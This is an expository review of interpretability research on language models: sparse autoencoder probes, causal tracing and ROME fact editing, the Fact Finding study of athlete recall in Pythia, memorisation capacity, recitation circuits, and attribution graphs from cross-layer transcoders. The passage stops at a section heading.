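In March 2025 the DeepMind team reported on whether sparse autoencoders help with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests to a chat model. They expected classifiers built on a few meaningful features to work well on unfamiliar kinds of request, because such classifiers would be less likely to learn accidental patterns. They compared these classifiers with a linear probe trained directly on the model's activations.

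The linear probe was almost perfect, even on unfamiliar data. A classifier that used one dictionary feature could not even fit its training examples. With about 20 features, it did well on similar requests but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. The dictionaries were trained on general text, so Smith and colleagues trained them further on conversations, but this closed only about half the gap. The team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and suggested that the field had over-invested in them.

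The dictionaries did help the team notice accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could detect such flaws about as well. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues) responded to results like these by arguing that sparse autoencoders are better at discovering unknown concepts than at acting on known ones. This is a reasonable defence of using them to study circuits, because a circuit may depend on quantities that nobody expected, while a probe needs labelled examples of a concept someone has already thought of.

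Another of DeepMind's results is harder to answer this way. Linear probes trained on the dictionaries' reconstructions did significantly worse on unfamiliar requests than probes trained on the original activations. The reconstructions had lost information about harmful intent, and in a circuit built from the dictionaries' features, that information would be in the error nodes.

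## 2022-2024: The attempt to explain how a model recalls facts

To complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", a language model has to use information stored in its weights, because the prompt does not contain the answer. In the indirect-object task, the answer was in the prompt, and attention heads only had to find it and copy it. To find which weights supply the fact, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used denoising patches on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. In their method, called causal tracing, they added random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" instead of switching to a contrasting prompt, then restored one clean activation at a time and measured how far the probability of "Seattle" recovered.

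Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream only at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.

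Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle MLP layers take in a subject's name and add the subject's properties to the residual stream, and that later attention heads carry these properties to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduces the tracing results on Gemma 2 2B, so the pattern is not limited to GPT-2.

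### Editing a fact

If this account is right, changing one MLP layer should be enough to change a fact. Meng and colleagues tested this with a method called ROME (rank-one model editing). ROME treats the vector of an MLP layer's neuron activations, k, as a key that identifies the subject. It treats the layer's output, Wk, where W holds the output weights, as the value stored under that key. To store a new value v* under the key k*, it changes the matrix:

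new W = W + (v* − Wk*) (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

Multiplying the new matrix by k* gives v*. The outputs for other subjects change to the extent that their keys overlap with k*. If we leave out C, an edit to the key (1, 0) has no effect on the key (0, 1), but the key (0.6, 0.8) receives 60 per cent of the change. C describes the keys that occur in ordinary text, and including it steers the edit away from directions that many of those keys share.

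The researchers then gave the model false facts, such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". They checked whether it preferred the new answer to the true one, including when they rephrased the prompt. They also checked whether it still preferred the true answer for similar subjects.

| GPT-2 XL | New answer preferred | Same, rephrased prompt | Similar subjects still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
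| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Ordinary training on the new fact, one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME worked best at the subject's last token in the middle layers, where causal tracing had shown large effects. This seemingly strong confirmation came from comparing averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) made the comparison one fact at a time in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. For 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, they measured how much each layer mattered in causal tracing and how well ROME could overwrite the fact there.

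Tracing results and editing success were almost unrelated. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent. At layer 6, which ROME edits by default in GPT-J, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to overwrite (a correlation of −0.13). Tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet edits outside those layers still worked.

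ROME's average success was above 96 per cent at every layer tried except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods, and erased or strengthened facts instead of replacing them. The choice of layer explained less of the variation in these experiments, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points to the variation explained. Hase and colleagues suggest that information about a subject builds up over many layers, so a strong enough change in one layer can override what the others supply. Tracing may still show correctly where the information is during a run, but a successful edit is poor evidence that the fact was stored in the edited layer.

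### From the subject to the answer

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva et al., 2023) described factual recall in three steps. MLP layers add facts about the subject to the representation of its last token. Information about the relation, such as "is in the country of", moves to the end of the prompt. Attention heads in later layers then extract the attribute that matches the relation.

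The last step turned out to be less selective than this suggests. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, split each attention head's direct effect on the logits according to the token the head was attending to. In Pythia 2.8B, they found four mechanisms that contribute to the answer:

- Subject heads attend to the subject and raise the logits of its attributes, whatever the question. One raises "basketball" even after "Michael Jordan is from the country of".
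- Relation heads attend to the relation and raise many answers of the right type, whatever the subject.
- Mixed heads attend to both and make both kinds of contribution.
- MLP layers at the last token also raise many answers of the right type.

For "The Colosseum is in the country of", the subject ("Colosseum") supports "Italy" and "Rome", while the relation ("country of") supports "Italy" and "Spain". "Italy" wins because both support it. Chughtai and colleagues compare this to a test for divisibility by 6 in which a number gets one point for being even and another for being a multiple of 3, and passes if its total is above 1.5. The number 12 passes with 2 points, but 8 gets only 1 because it is not a multiple of 3.

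Patching the strongest relation heads did not lower performance on average, which is what one would expect if their output doesn't depend on the subject. However, the prompts came from a small handwritten set, and early results suggested that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

The study also shows a limitation of earlier circuits. Wang and colleagues used the logit difference between names, which cancels out anything that raises all names equally, so their indirect-object circuit doesn't explain how GPT-2 small comes to predict a name at all.

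The mechanism also runs in only one direction, from a subject to its attributes. Meng and colleagues had found that changing the model's output about the Space Needle doesn't change its output about Seattle's landmarks, so changing both takes two edits. Chughtai and colleagues think this one-way recall partly explains why models trained on "A is B" often fail to infer "B is A", though they call their evidence indirect.

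### Reducing the problem to five layers

None of this work explained how the MLP layers turn a name into facts. In *Fact Finding*, a series of posts from Google DeepMind, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to explain this neuron by neuron. They chose to study factual recall because they expected to find superposition there. There are always more facts to learn, so a model benefits from packing them into shared neurons, whereas it can finish learning to identify indirect objects. The model also has to read each name as a whole, because Adam Smith shares a first name with Adam Driver and a last name with Will Smith.

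The task was to recall whether an athlete plays baseball, basketball or American football. Each prompt gave one example, that Tiger Woods plays golf, and continued "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The team used Pythia 2.8B, the smallest model that could do this for many athletes. From a larger list, they kept 1,500 athletes for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50 per cent. They set this threshold to exclude answers that were correct by chance, since picking one of the three sports at random would be right for a third of the athletes whose sport the model couldn't recall.

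The Google DeepMind team used path patching to work back from the answer and found that one attention head in layer 16 did much of the extraction. Several other important heads relied largely on its output. Multiplying the head's output-value matrix by the unembedding gives one direction for each sport, and the team used these three directions as a probe. Because the probe comes from the model's own weights, it is less likely than a trained classifier to pick up accidental patterns in the data.

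They then applied the probe at earlier layers and removed parts of the model that seemed unnecessary:

| What remains | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full model | 100%, by selection |
| Later layers replaced by the probe at layer 16 | 98% |
| Probe moved to the end of layer 6 | about 90% |
| Text before the name removed, and attention ablated from layer 2 onwards | 85% |
| The MLP in layer 1 ablated as well | 81% |

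Including layers up to 15 would have raised the last two figures to 94 and 90 per cent, but the team thought the later MLPs were mostly strengthening information already there. Ablating the attention heads in either layer 0 or layer 1 was catastrophic, because these heads combine the parts of the name.

For athletes whose names have only two tokens, the team simplified the input further by replacing everything before layer 2 with the sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname. The remaining stack of five MLP layers, numbers 2 to 6, had about 10,000 neurons per layer. It turned the sum into scores for three sports and was right for 86 per cent of these athletes. Reducing the 2.8-billion-parameter model to these layers isolated the step that earlier work had left unexplained.

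### Recognising the name in one step

A sum of two name vectors is an awkward starting point. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both play basketball, but this is no reason to think that a Michael Duncan would. Any score that is a linear function of the sum obeys the following rule:

score(Michael Jordan) + score(Tim Duncan) = score(Michael Duncan) + score(Tim Jordan)

If the layers combined the names linearly and both real players scored highly for basketball, at least one of the invented players would have to score highly too. The layers therefore have to combine the names nonlinearly, as the AND neuron combines its inputs in the exclusive-or network. A neuron computing ReLU(Michael + Jordan − 1) would respond only to the full name, but using a separate neuron for every athlete would be wasteful.

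The Google DeepMind team called its first hypothesis single-step detokenization. Under this hypothesis, neurons would convert an athlete's name directly into all the facts the model has stored about that person, in a single step, and each neuron would respond to several athletes. For example, a neuron computing ReLU(Michael + Tim + Jordan + Duncan − 1) responds to Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, but also mistakenly to "Tim Jordan". If each athlete activates a different combination of such neurons, their combined outputs reinforce the correct facts and the errors mostly cancel. The team tested three consequences of this hypothesis.

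If recognition takes one step, the five MLP layers should work independently of one another. The researchers mean-ablated the path from each MLP to each later one, leaving its path to the extracting heads intact. Performance dropped significantly, especially for paths from layer 2. This suggests that recognition takes more than one step but does not prove it, since an early layer might only rescale the surname's representation in a way that later layers depend on.

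If the hypothesis were right, the same neurons should also matter for every fact about a person, because the model has to recognise the same name each time. The team collected nine facts that the model knew about Michael Jordan, including his sport, his shirt number and his role in *Space Jam*. They ablated each neuron in turn and compared its effects on different facts. The correlations were very low, except for a moderate one between two facts whose answers were both years. This contradicts the hypothesis fairly directly, although the team tested only one athlete, and self-repair could distort the effect of ablating one neuron.

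Finally, the neurons that write the sport should be the ones that combine the names. To test this, the team measured how much more a neuron responds to a full name than its two parts would predict:

excess = Michael Jordan − other Michaels − other Jordans + everyone else

Each term is an average activation. If these averages are 3, 1, 1 and 0, the excess is 1. A neuron that only adds the two names has an excess of 0. The team measured the excess before and after each neuron's nonlinear function to separate neurons that combine the names from neurons that pass on a combination computed earlier. For the median athlete, the neurons' own combining accounted for only about 23 per cent of the excess that reached the sport probe, so earlier layers must have done much of the combining. The researchers were wary of this measurement because it was elaborate and involved many subjective choices, but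 all three tests supported the same conclusion.

### Hashing followed by lookup

The second hypothesis allows for an intermediate step. In computing, a hash function turns an input into an output that looks random, so similar inputs no longer have similar outputs. The first few MLPs might do something like this to names, giving "Michael Jordan" a representation nearly perpendicular to that of every other name, including other Michaels. Later MLPs could then look up this representation. A neuron whose input weights are the sum of the hashed representations of all baseball players would respond to those players' names but not to other names.

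Under pure hashing, a linear probe would predict the sport no better than chance until the lookup began, and then its accuracy would jump. The team trained a probe after each layer on 80 per cent of the names and tested it on the rest. Accuracy was already about 50 per cent on the summed name vectors, compared with 33 per cent for guessing, and it rose fairly smoothly from there. The rise was larger between layers 4 and 5, so the layers may specialise to some extent.

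A hash should also treat known and invented names alike, because it has no information about which people exist. The team created invented names by recombining first names and surnames from their list, then compared the size of the MLP outputs. Known names produced larger outputs, even in layers 1 and 2. Together with the probe result, this rules out the strict form of the hypothesis.

One prediction did hold up. If the layers were linear, the midpoint of their outputs for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would equal the midpoint for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. The team measured the distance between such midpoints on a scale from 0, for a linear layer, to about 1, where the midpoints are no closer than those of unrelated names. Most of the MLPs scored 0.6 to 0.7, while MLPs with shuffled weights scored 0.2 to 0.4, so training had made the layers better at separating names that share a part.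 But any MLP is nonlinear, and the result doesn't show that separating names is all the early layers do.

The researchers also found a neuron in layer 5 that looks like part of a lookup. If we pick one baseball player and one other athlete at random, the neuron responds more to the baseball player about 89 per cent of the time. Replacing its activation with the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. Earlier layers had produced some of the baseball information in the neuron's input, but the neuron still distinguished the players fairly well when the team removed that information. It was also polysemantic, responding to "External" in "External Links" and to "goal" in "goalkeeping".

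In a further experiment, the team removed from each athlete's representation everything that the other athletes' representations could account for. The baseball neuron could still pick out baseball players slightly better than chance. This doesn't establish that it recognised individuals, which was the initial interpretation. If each representation is a shared "baseball" direction plus a lot of noise, the subtraction may leave some of that direction behind, and the neuron could be responding to what remains. A looser hypothesis, in which the early layers partly hash names and partly identify the sport, fits all the results, but the researchers found no good way to test it.

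### The advice to leave the layers closed

The study thus explained what the five layers produce but not how. Nanda and colleagues call the output a multi-token embedding, a vector for a whole name from which a linear probe can read attributes such as the sport. They recommend treating the early MLPs as a black box, as researchers already do with the table of embeddings for single tokens. Circuit researchers could then focus on how later parts of the model use the facts.

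Treating the early layers as a closed box is reasonable for athletes' names, because removing the text before the name hardly affected the result. The layers seem to do little there except add facts about the person. For text in general, however, the team found it only approximately true that the early layers depend on nearby text, and it expected recall that takes several steps of reasoning to work differently. Treating the layers as a closed box also makes it hard to check that researchers have found every fact the layers add.

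The team had not tried sparse autoencoders and doubted that they would solve the problem, since even a dictionary with a feature for Michael Jordan would not explain how the model looks up his sport. Another researcher suggested retraining the layers to change one athlete's sport and checking which weights changed. Nanda replied that this could not distinguish editing the stored fact from adding a new one that overrides it, a problem that Hase and colleagues' results had already raised.

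The project took six or seven months of full-time work. The researchers came to suspect that memorisation itself was the difficulty, because it may leave no meaningful intermediate steps to find. But they also had too little data to identify a mechanism, with only 1,500 facts for 50,000 neurons, so their failure is weaker evidence about what is possible than the effort might suggest.

About a year later, Nanda called the results "fairly negative" and said they had been a reason to move away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. Nanda admitted to bias but still considered the reduction to five layers one of the most trustworthy studies of factual recall. Nanda had seen little work build on it.

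Others have since built MLPs to hold chosen facts instead of dissecting trained ones. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) did this in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, though they still described the mechanisms of fact storage as unclear. In the construction described in Hazy Research's *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026), an MLP compares its input with a set of stored keys and returns a sum of the stored values, weighted by how well each key matches. An MLP can therefore store facts in a way people understand, at least when people design it. This doesn't show that training produces anything like this design, and the five layers in Pythia gave little sign of it.

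## 2023-2026: Why memorisation may have no circuit to find

After failing to explain how five MLP layers turn athletes' names into sports, the Google DeepMind team asked whether a circuit could ever explain such a lookup. In *How to Think About Interpreting Memorisation* (2023), the fourth post of *Fact Finding*, they argued that it could not if the task is pure memorisation. They distinguished microfeatures, which are specific to one example, such as being the name Michael Jordan, from macrofeatures, which many examples share, such as having the first name George. A macrofeature could support a general rule. The team compared this to physics, where the temperature of a gas is macroscopic and the position of each molecule is microscopic.

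### The argument step by step

1. In a pure memorisation task, known examples tell you nothing about new ones beyond how common each answer is. Knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers doesn't help you work out which team Donovan Mitchell plays for.
2. Such a task has no macrofeature that is both relevant to the answer and available before the lookup. If it had one, you could use it to guess the answers for new examples, and the task would not be pure memorisation. "First name is George" is available but irrelevant. "Plays basketball" is relevant, but it is the answer the network has yet to find.
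3. The network's intermediate states must therefore represent either irrelevant macrofeatures, which don't determine the answer, or mixtures of microfeatures with no simpler description.
4. A circuit needs intermediate quantities that a person can understand and that the network uses to reach the answer. Here there are none, so the only full explanation is the lookup table itself, a list of every input with its output.

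Suppose someone labels four names + or − at random, and a network decides each label by adding the contributions of two neurons.

| Name | Label | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | + | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| B | − | 1 | −3 | −2 |
| C | + | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| D | − | −2 | 1 | −1 |

The sum has the right sign for every name. Neuron 1 alone is right only for A and D, and neuron 2 alone only for B and C, so each does no better than chance. Neuron 1 is positive for A and B, but these names have nothing relevant in common. The best description of the neuron is 3 × "is A" + 1 × "is B" − 1 × "is C" − 2 × "is D", which repeats its column of the table. Many other pairs of columns would have given the same sums.

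Any neuron, even a curve detector in InceptionV1, has a description like this on a finite list of inputs. But the curve detector also has a much shorter description, which predicts its response to new images. For the athletes, the full table would have 1,500 rows and 50,000 columns, so it would use 75 million numbers to account for 1,500 answers.

The team also trained toy networks to map pairs of integers to arbitrary labels, so that there was no hidden rule to learn. These networks were no easier to interpret, and the team left them out of the post because the results were all negative.

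### Memorisation with rules of thumb

Many tasks combine memorisation with a rule that usually works. To form an English plural, you can usually add "s", but you have to memorise "children". A circuit could explain how a network applies the rule, and perhaps how a stored exception overrides it, but not how the network looks up the exception.

Facts can also be related to one another even when nothing in the input predicts them. An athlete's name may reveal neither their team nor their sport, but the team determines the sport. A network could look up the team and infer the sport from it, which would make "plays for the Lakers" a meaningful intermediate step. The argument applies fully only to the first lookup. The sports task was not quite pure memorisation, since a surname alone gives some indication of the sport, and the cultural origin of a name might too.

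### What the argument leaves open

A network with a separate neuron for each athlete would be easy to read, because "is Michael Jordan" is a microfeature with an obvious meaning. Neurons therefore become unreadable when the network shares them among many facts, not from memorisation alone. This doesn't refute the conclusion, because the graph of a network with separate neurons would still be a lookup table.

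The argument also doesn't rule out structure in how the network organises its table. Each neuron might be a weak classifier whose errors are unrelated to those of the others, so that the errors mostly cancel when their outputs are added. The Google DeepMind team saw no efficient way to search for this kind of structure, because each hypothesis they rejected had many close variants. They also doubted that finding it would be much use without meaningful intermediate states. The second objection seems too strong to me as a general rule, because knowing which facts interfere with one another could help us predict a network's mistakes.

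Lawrence Chan, who had helped develop causal scrubbing, offered a purer example of memorisation than athletes' names. Developers put random sequences of characters, called canary strings, into documents to check later whether a model has trained on those documents. Language models can often repeat these strings, which have no macrofeatures. Chan thought that a large enough sparse autoencoder might well have a feature for Michael Jordan, but he couldn't see how an autoencoder would help with a string that occurs once and has no internal structure. He hoped that no interesting reasoning depends mainly on this kind of lookup.

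### How much a network can store

Sharing neurons saves a great deal of space. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured the capacity of small transformers by training them on random strings, which offer nothing to generalise from. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits of information. The number of bits a model had memorised was:

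bits memorised = information in the strings − bits needed to encode them using the model

The amount of information the models stored rose as the researchers added strings, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 strings. Doubling the precision of the parameters raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

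The figure depends on the set-up. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li found about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when models saw each fact 1,000 times, even in models without MLP layers. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits for its small transformers in a random-data test modelled on that of Morris and colleagues. This spread is a reason for caution about *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates models' unknown parameter counts from their factual knowledge.

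Even at the middle figure of 2 bits per weight, a separate neuron for each athlete seems to be far more capacity than the task needs. A neuron in the Pythia model has about 5,000 weights, which could hold 10,000 bits. Choosing among three sports takes 1.6 bits, so the same weights could in principle store the sports of about 6,000 athletes.

Limited capacity also encourages generalisation. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models began to do better on new text only once the training data exceeded their capacity. This may be because a model that can't store every example separately has to use what the examples share. Llama 3 8B trained on 15 trillion tokens, so at 3.6 bits per parameter it could store only about 0.002 bits per token. It cannot have memorised most of its training text, and whatever it did memorise probably had to share weights with many other things.

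### Layers built to hold facts

In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025), Dugan, Garcia and colleagues calculated a layer's weights directly from a list of facts. The first part of the layer turns each key, such as the vector for "France", into a short code. The second part expands the code into a vector that gives "Paris" a higher score than any other answer. For F facts, the code needs about log F numbers. These layers needed 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than an earlier construction, and their size grew with the number of facts at the same rate as trained layers.

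A one-layer transformer learned to use these layers only after Dugan and colleagues removed its residual connections and froze parts of its attention layer to stop it from bypassing the MLP or storing the facts elsewhere. They could then replace the MLP with one that stored different facts, and the transformer gave the new answers without further training. Its loss on unrelated tokens rose by only about 3 per cent. An ordinary transformer has no such restrictions, so its facts may not be confined to its MLPs.

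Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *MLPs are Hebbians* that almost any MLP, not just one built for the purpose, is exactly equivalent to a sum of stored values weighted by each key's similarity to the input. In the earlier example of four names, + becomes 1 and − becomes −1. If the input is A, its similarity to itself might be 1, and its similarities to B, C and D might be 0.2, 0.3 and −0.1. The output is then 1 − 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.2, which has the right sign. The first term is the signal and the other three are cross-talk. If the similarities to B, C and D were 0.6, −0.3 and 0.3 instead, the cross-talk would be −1.2 and the output would be −0.2, which has the wrong sign.

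The original argument allowed for this kind of structure. The structure explains errors in terms of the names the layer confuses, and shows why sharing works as long as the cross-talk stays small. But the sum has a term for every stored fact, so its parts are still microfeatures. The theorem also applies to layers that generalise, so being able to write a layer in this form is no evidence that it memorises.

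### Separating memories from shared mechanisms

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried to separate memorised content from the parts of a model that many inputs use. They used curvature, which is how sharply the loss bends upwards as the weights move in some direction. Earlier work had found sharp curvature around individual memorised examples, but averaging over many examples reverses the pattern, so that shared directions have the higher curvature. For example, 1,000 examples might each have a curvature of 1 along a shared direction, while one memorised example among them has a curvature of 100 along a direction that no other example uses. The average over all 1,000 is then 1 along the shared direction and 0.1 along the other.

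The researchers therefore removed the directions with low average curvature from three late MLP layers of OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data. They then compared the edited model's performance with the original's.

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
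| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

On one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Accuracy on factual questions fell most for rare kinds of fact. It fell by 78 per cent on questions about which company a chief executive runs or who runs a given company, but hardly changed for some common relations.

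The results partly support Chan's hope, since logical reasoning survived an edit that nearly eliminated recitation. But the edit may have removed more than memories. Merullo and colleagues point out that a precise mechanism used by few inputs would also have low average curvature, which could be why arithmetic suffered. A simpler edit that ignored curvature and trimmed the weight matrices by size suppressed recitation about as well. The curvature-based edit also left the early layers alone, so it provides little evidence about the kind of lookup the athlete study had found there.

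Averages like these can't be used to identify individual memories. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that a related measure shows when an image generator has begun to memorise its training data, but not how many copies of a particular image the data contained.

### What starts a recitation

A model may have a circuit for starting to recite a text even if it has none for the text itself. Lasy, Knees and Woltran looked for such a circuit in GPT-Neo 125M in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025). They found 4,047 Wikipedia passages for which the model, given 50 tokens, reproduced the next 50 exactly. They then shortened each opening until the model stopped following the original, to find the point where a single token determined whether it would recite.

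They used EAP-IG to find a circuit of 141 edges, 0.43 per cent of the total, for the decision to start reciting. A second circuit, for continuing a recitation, had only 14 edges. Both had faithfulness scores of at least 0.95. Corrupting the first circuit also disrupted continuation, lowering the model's accuracy on the next memorised token from 97 to 13 per cent. The 14-edge circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.41 on the decision to start.

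Stopping recitation was far easier than causing it. On computer code, corrupting the larger circuit cut accuracy on memorised tokens from 78 to 9 per cent, but restoring the smaller circuit in a corrupted run raised accuracy only from 10 to 13 per cent. With zero or mean ablation, the smaller circuit produced almost no correct tokens. Lasy and colleagues were themselves suspicious of a 14-edge circuit. Its contrasting inputs differed in their last token, for example "field" (followed by "hockey") and "politician" (followed by "who"), so the circuit may do little more than pass on that token.

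They suggest that a compact trigger controls when the model uses memorised text, while the text itself is spread through the model. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) report a compatible result in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*. They could stop Pythia models of up to 1 billion parameters from reciting the sampled texts by ablating a single attention head. A head whose removal affects many unrelated texts probably does something needed to recite all of them, such as picking out the context that identifies each one, and it need not contain any of the texts itself.

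### Facts that a model stores but cannot use

The same distinction matters for facts that a model learns after its main training. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, trained six models on biomedical and academic facts the models hardly knew. One fact might link embryos to the gene IGFBP3, and another might link that gene to the drug mecasermin. The researchers asked the models which drug targets the genes expressed in embryos, a question that requires both facts.

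The models recalled at least 97 per cent of the individual facts but correctly answered only 5 to 18 per cent of the two-step questions. To find out whether the missing information was already in the model, Dai and colleagues copied the representation of the first entity ("embryo") from one layer to another while the model processed the same question. With the best choice of layers, accuracy rose to between 18 and 54 per cent, or 2.2 to 6.2 times the original level. In Qwen 2.5 7B it rose from 12 to 50 per cent, whereas inserting the representation of an unrelated fact raised it only to 19 per cent.

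These figures are an upper limit because the researchers chose the layers by their results. But the patch added no outside information, so many of the failures must have come from how the model routed the information it already had. The best patches moved representations from early or late layers into the middle ones, where the model seems to combine facts. The researchers then trained models to make an entity's middle-layer representations more like its later-layer ones. This nearly doubled accuracy on two-step questions in two Qwen models and raised it by about 20 per cent in two Llama models, without patching at test time.

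Dai and colleagues did not explain how the weights encode the link between embryos and IGFBP3, and they didn't need to. Circuit methods can address where a fact becomes available and which later layers can use it, which are questions about meaningful quantities.

### Explaining an answer by its training data

For the lookup itself, the Google DeepMind team suggested asking why a model gives an answer instead of how. Influence functions estimate how an output would change if a particular training example had counted for slightly more or less. The explanation for "basketball" is then a list of influential training texts rather than a graph of neurons. This is trivial for a network trained only on a table of facts, because the relevant row explains the answer. A language model picks up facts while learning to predict text, so the influential examples could be harder to guess.

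The Pythia study by Eichin and colleagues uses a related method. It splits the change in a text's loss at each training step into contributions from the individual training texts:

change in loss = −(sensitivity of the text's loss) × (size of the weight update) × (alignment)

Alignment is 1 if the update points in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, 0 if it doesn't change the loss, and negative if it raises the loss. With a sensitivity of 2 and an update of size 0.1, an alignment of 0.3 lowers the loss by 0.06, while an alignment of −0.1 raises it by 0.02.

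The researchers compared memorised texts that occurred more than five times in the training data with those that occurred five times or fewer. In Pythia 1B, a text's alignment with its own updates was 0.3 to 0.4 for the frequent texts, about 0.25 for the rare ones, and 0.18 for texts the model had not memorised. Updates from other training data tended to erase the frequent texts but had almost no effect on the rare ones on average. This would explain why some texts need many repetitions while others stay memorised after a few.

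These results come from only 128 texts, and the researchers had to simulate the updates at saved checkpoints because the original updates were not fully available. But at step 10,000 of 143,000, a simple classifier that combined the measurements with the loss predicted with 91 per cent accuracy which texts the finished model would memorise, compared with 84 per cent for the loss alone.

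## 2025-2026: Tracing one prompt through a large model

To find the circuits for indirect objects and similar tasks, researchers needed many prompts built from a template, each paired with a contrasting input. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that works on a single prompt, without a contrasting input. It produces an attribution graph, which shows how active features influenced one another and the next token. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic had released five months earlier.

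### A substitute for the MLP layers

An ordinary transcoder imitates one MLP layer. A cross-layer transcoder imitates all of them together, with features that read from the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

- features at layer m = JumpReLU(E_m × residual stream at layer m)
- estimated MLP output at layer n = sum over all m ≤ n of D_mn × features at layer m

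E and D are the encoder and decoder matrices, and JumpReLU is a ReLU that also sets positive values below a threshold to zero. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, but because of the usual sparsity penalty, an average of 235 were active per token.

The cross-layer transcoder shortens the graphs because its features can write to several layers. Language models often repeat a feature across successive layers, perhaps to stop newer information from obscuring it. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder merged into features at layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read but may be less accurate. It also hides how Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other, which the longer graph shows.

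A replacement model uses the transcoder's estimates instead of the real MLP outputs and keeps the original attention layers. For an 18-layer research model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence, so easy cases did not inflate the figure.

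### From the substitute to a graph

The replacement model's output differs from the original's half the time, which makes it a poor basis for explaining any particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct it for the prompt they are studying. They run the original model, save its attention weights and the scaling factors from its normalisation steps, and hold these fixed in the replacement. As in the earlier circuits built from sparse autoencoders, they also add error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoder misses at each token and layer. The corrected model matches the original exactly on this prompt, but because the corrections guarantee this match, it is not evidence that both models take the same steps.

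With attention fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum of influences. As with ordinary transcoders, an earlier feature's influence is its activation times a weight, but this weight adds up every direct route between the two features, including those through attention heads. In this invented example, a "Texas" feature receives three influences:

| Source | Activation | Weight | Influence | Share of absolute total |
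|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" feature | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 71% |
| "state" feature | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 18% |
| error node | – | – | −0.3 | 11% |

The feature's input is 2.0 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 2.2, and if this is above its threshold, 2.2 is also its activation.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the algorithm next prunes the graph. It multiplies the shares along each path to the output. If "Texas" supplies 40 per cent of the input to a "say Austin" feature, which supplies half the input to the output, then "Dallas" has an influence of 0.71 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 14 per cent, along this path. The algorithm adds up each node's influence along all its paths and keeps the nodes responsible for about 80 per cent of the total. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges.

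Researchers then group related features by hand into "supernodes". For example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three of its features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, but only the word's initial D matters here, so researchers group them together. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features automatically, but none of their methods produced all the groupings they needed.

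The last step is to test the graph on the original model, usually by setting a group of features to a negative multiple of their normal activations. With attention frozen, suppressing a feature almost has to weaken the features it directly excites, because the graph's weights come from the same arithmetic. Checking whether the effect continues to later features and the output is more informative. Over 20 prompts, the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablation. Predictions were much worse for effects many layers later.

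### Dallas, Texas, Austin

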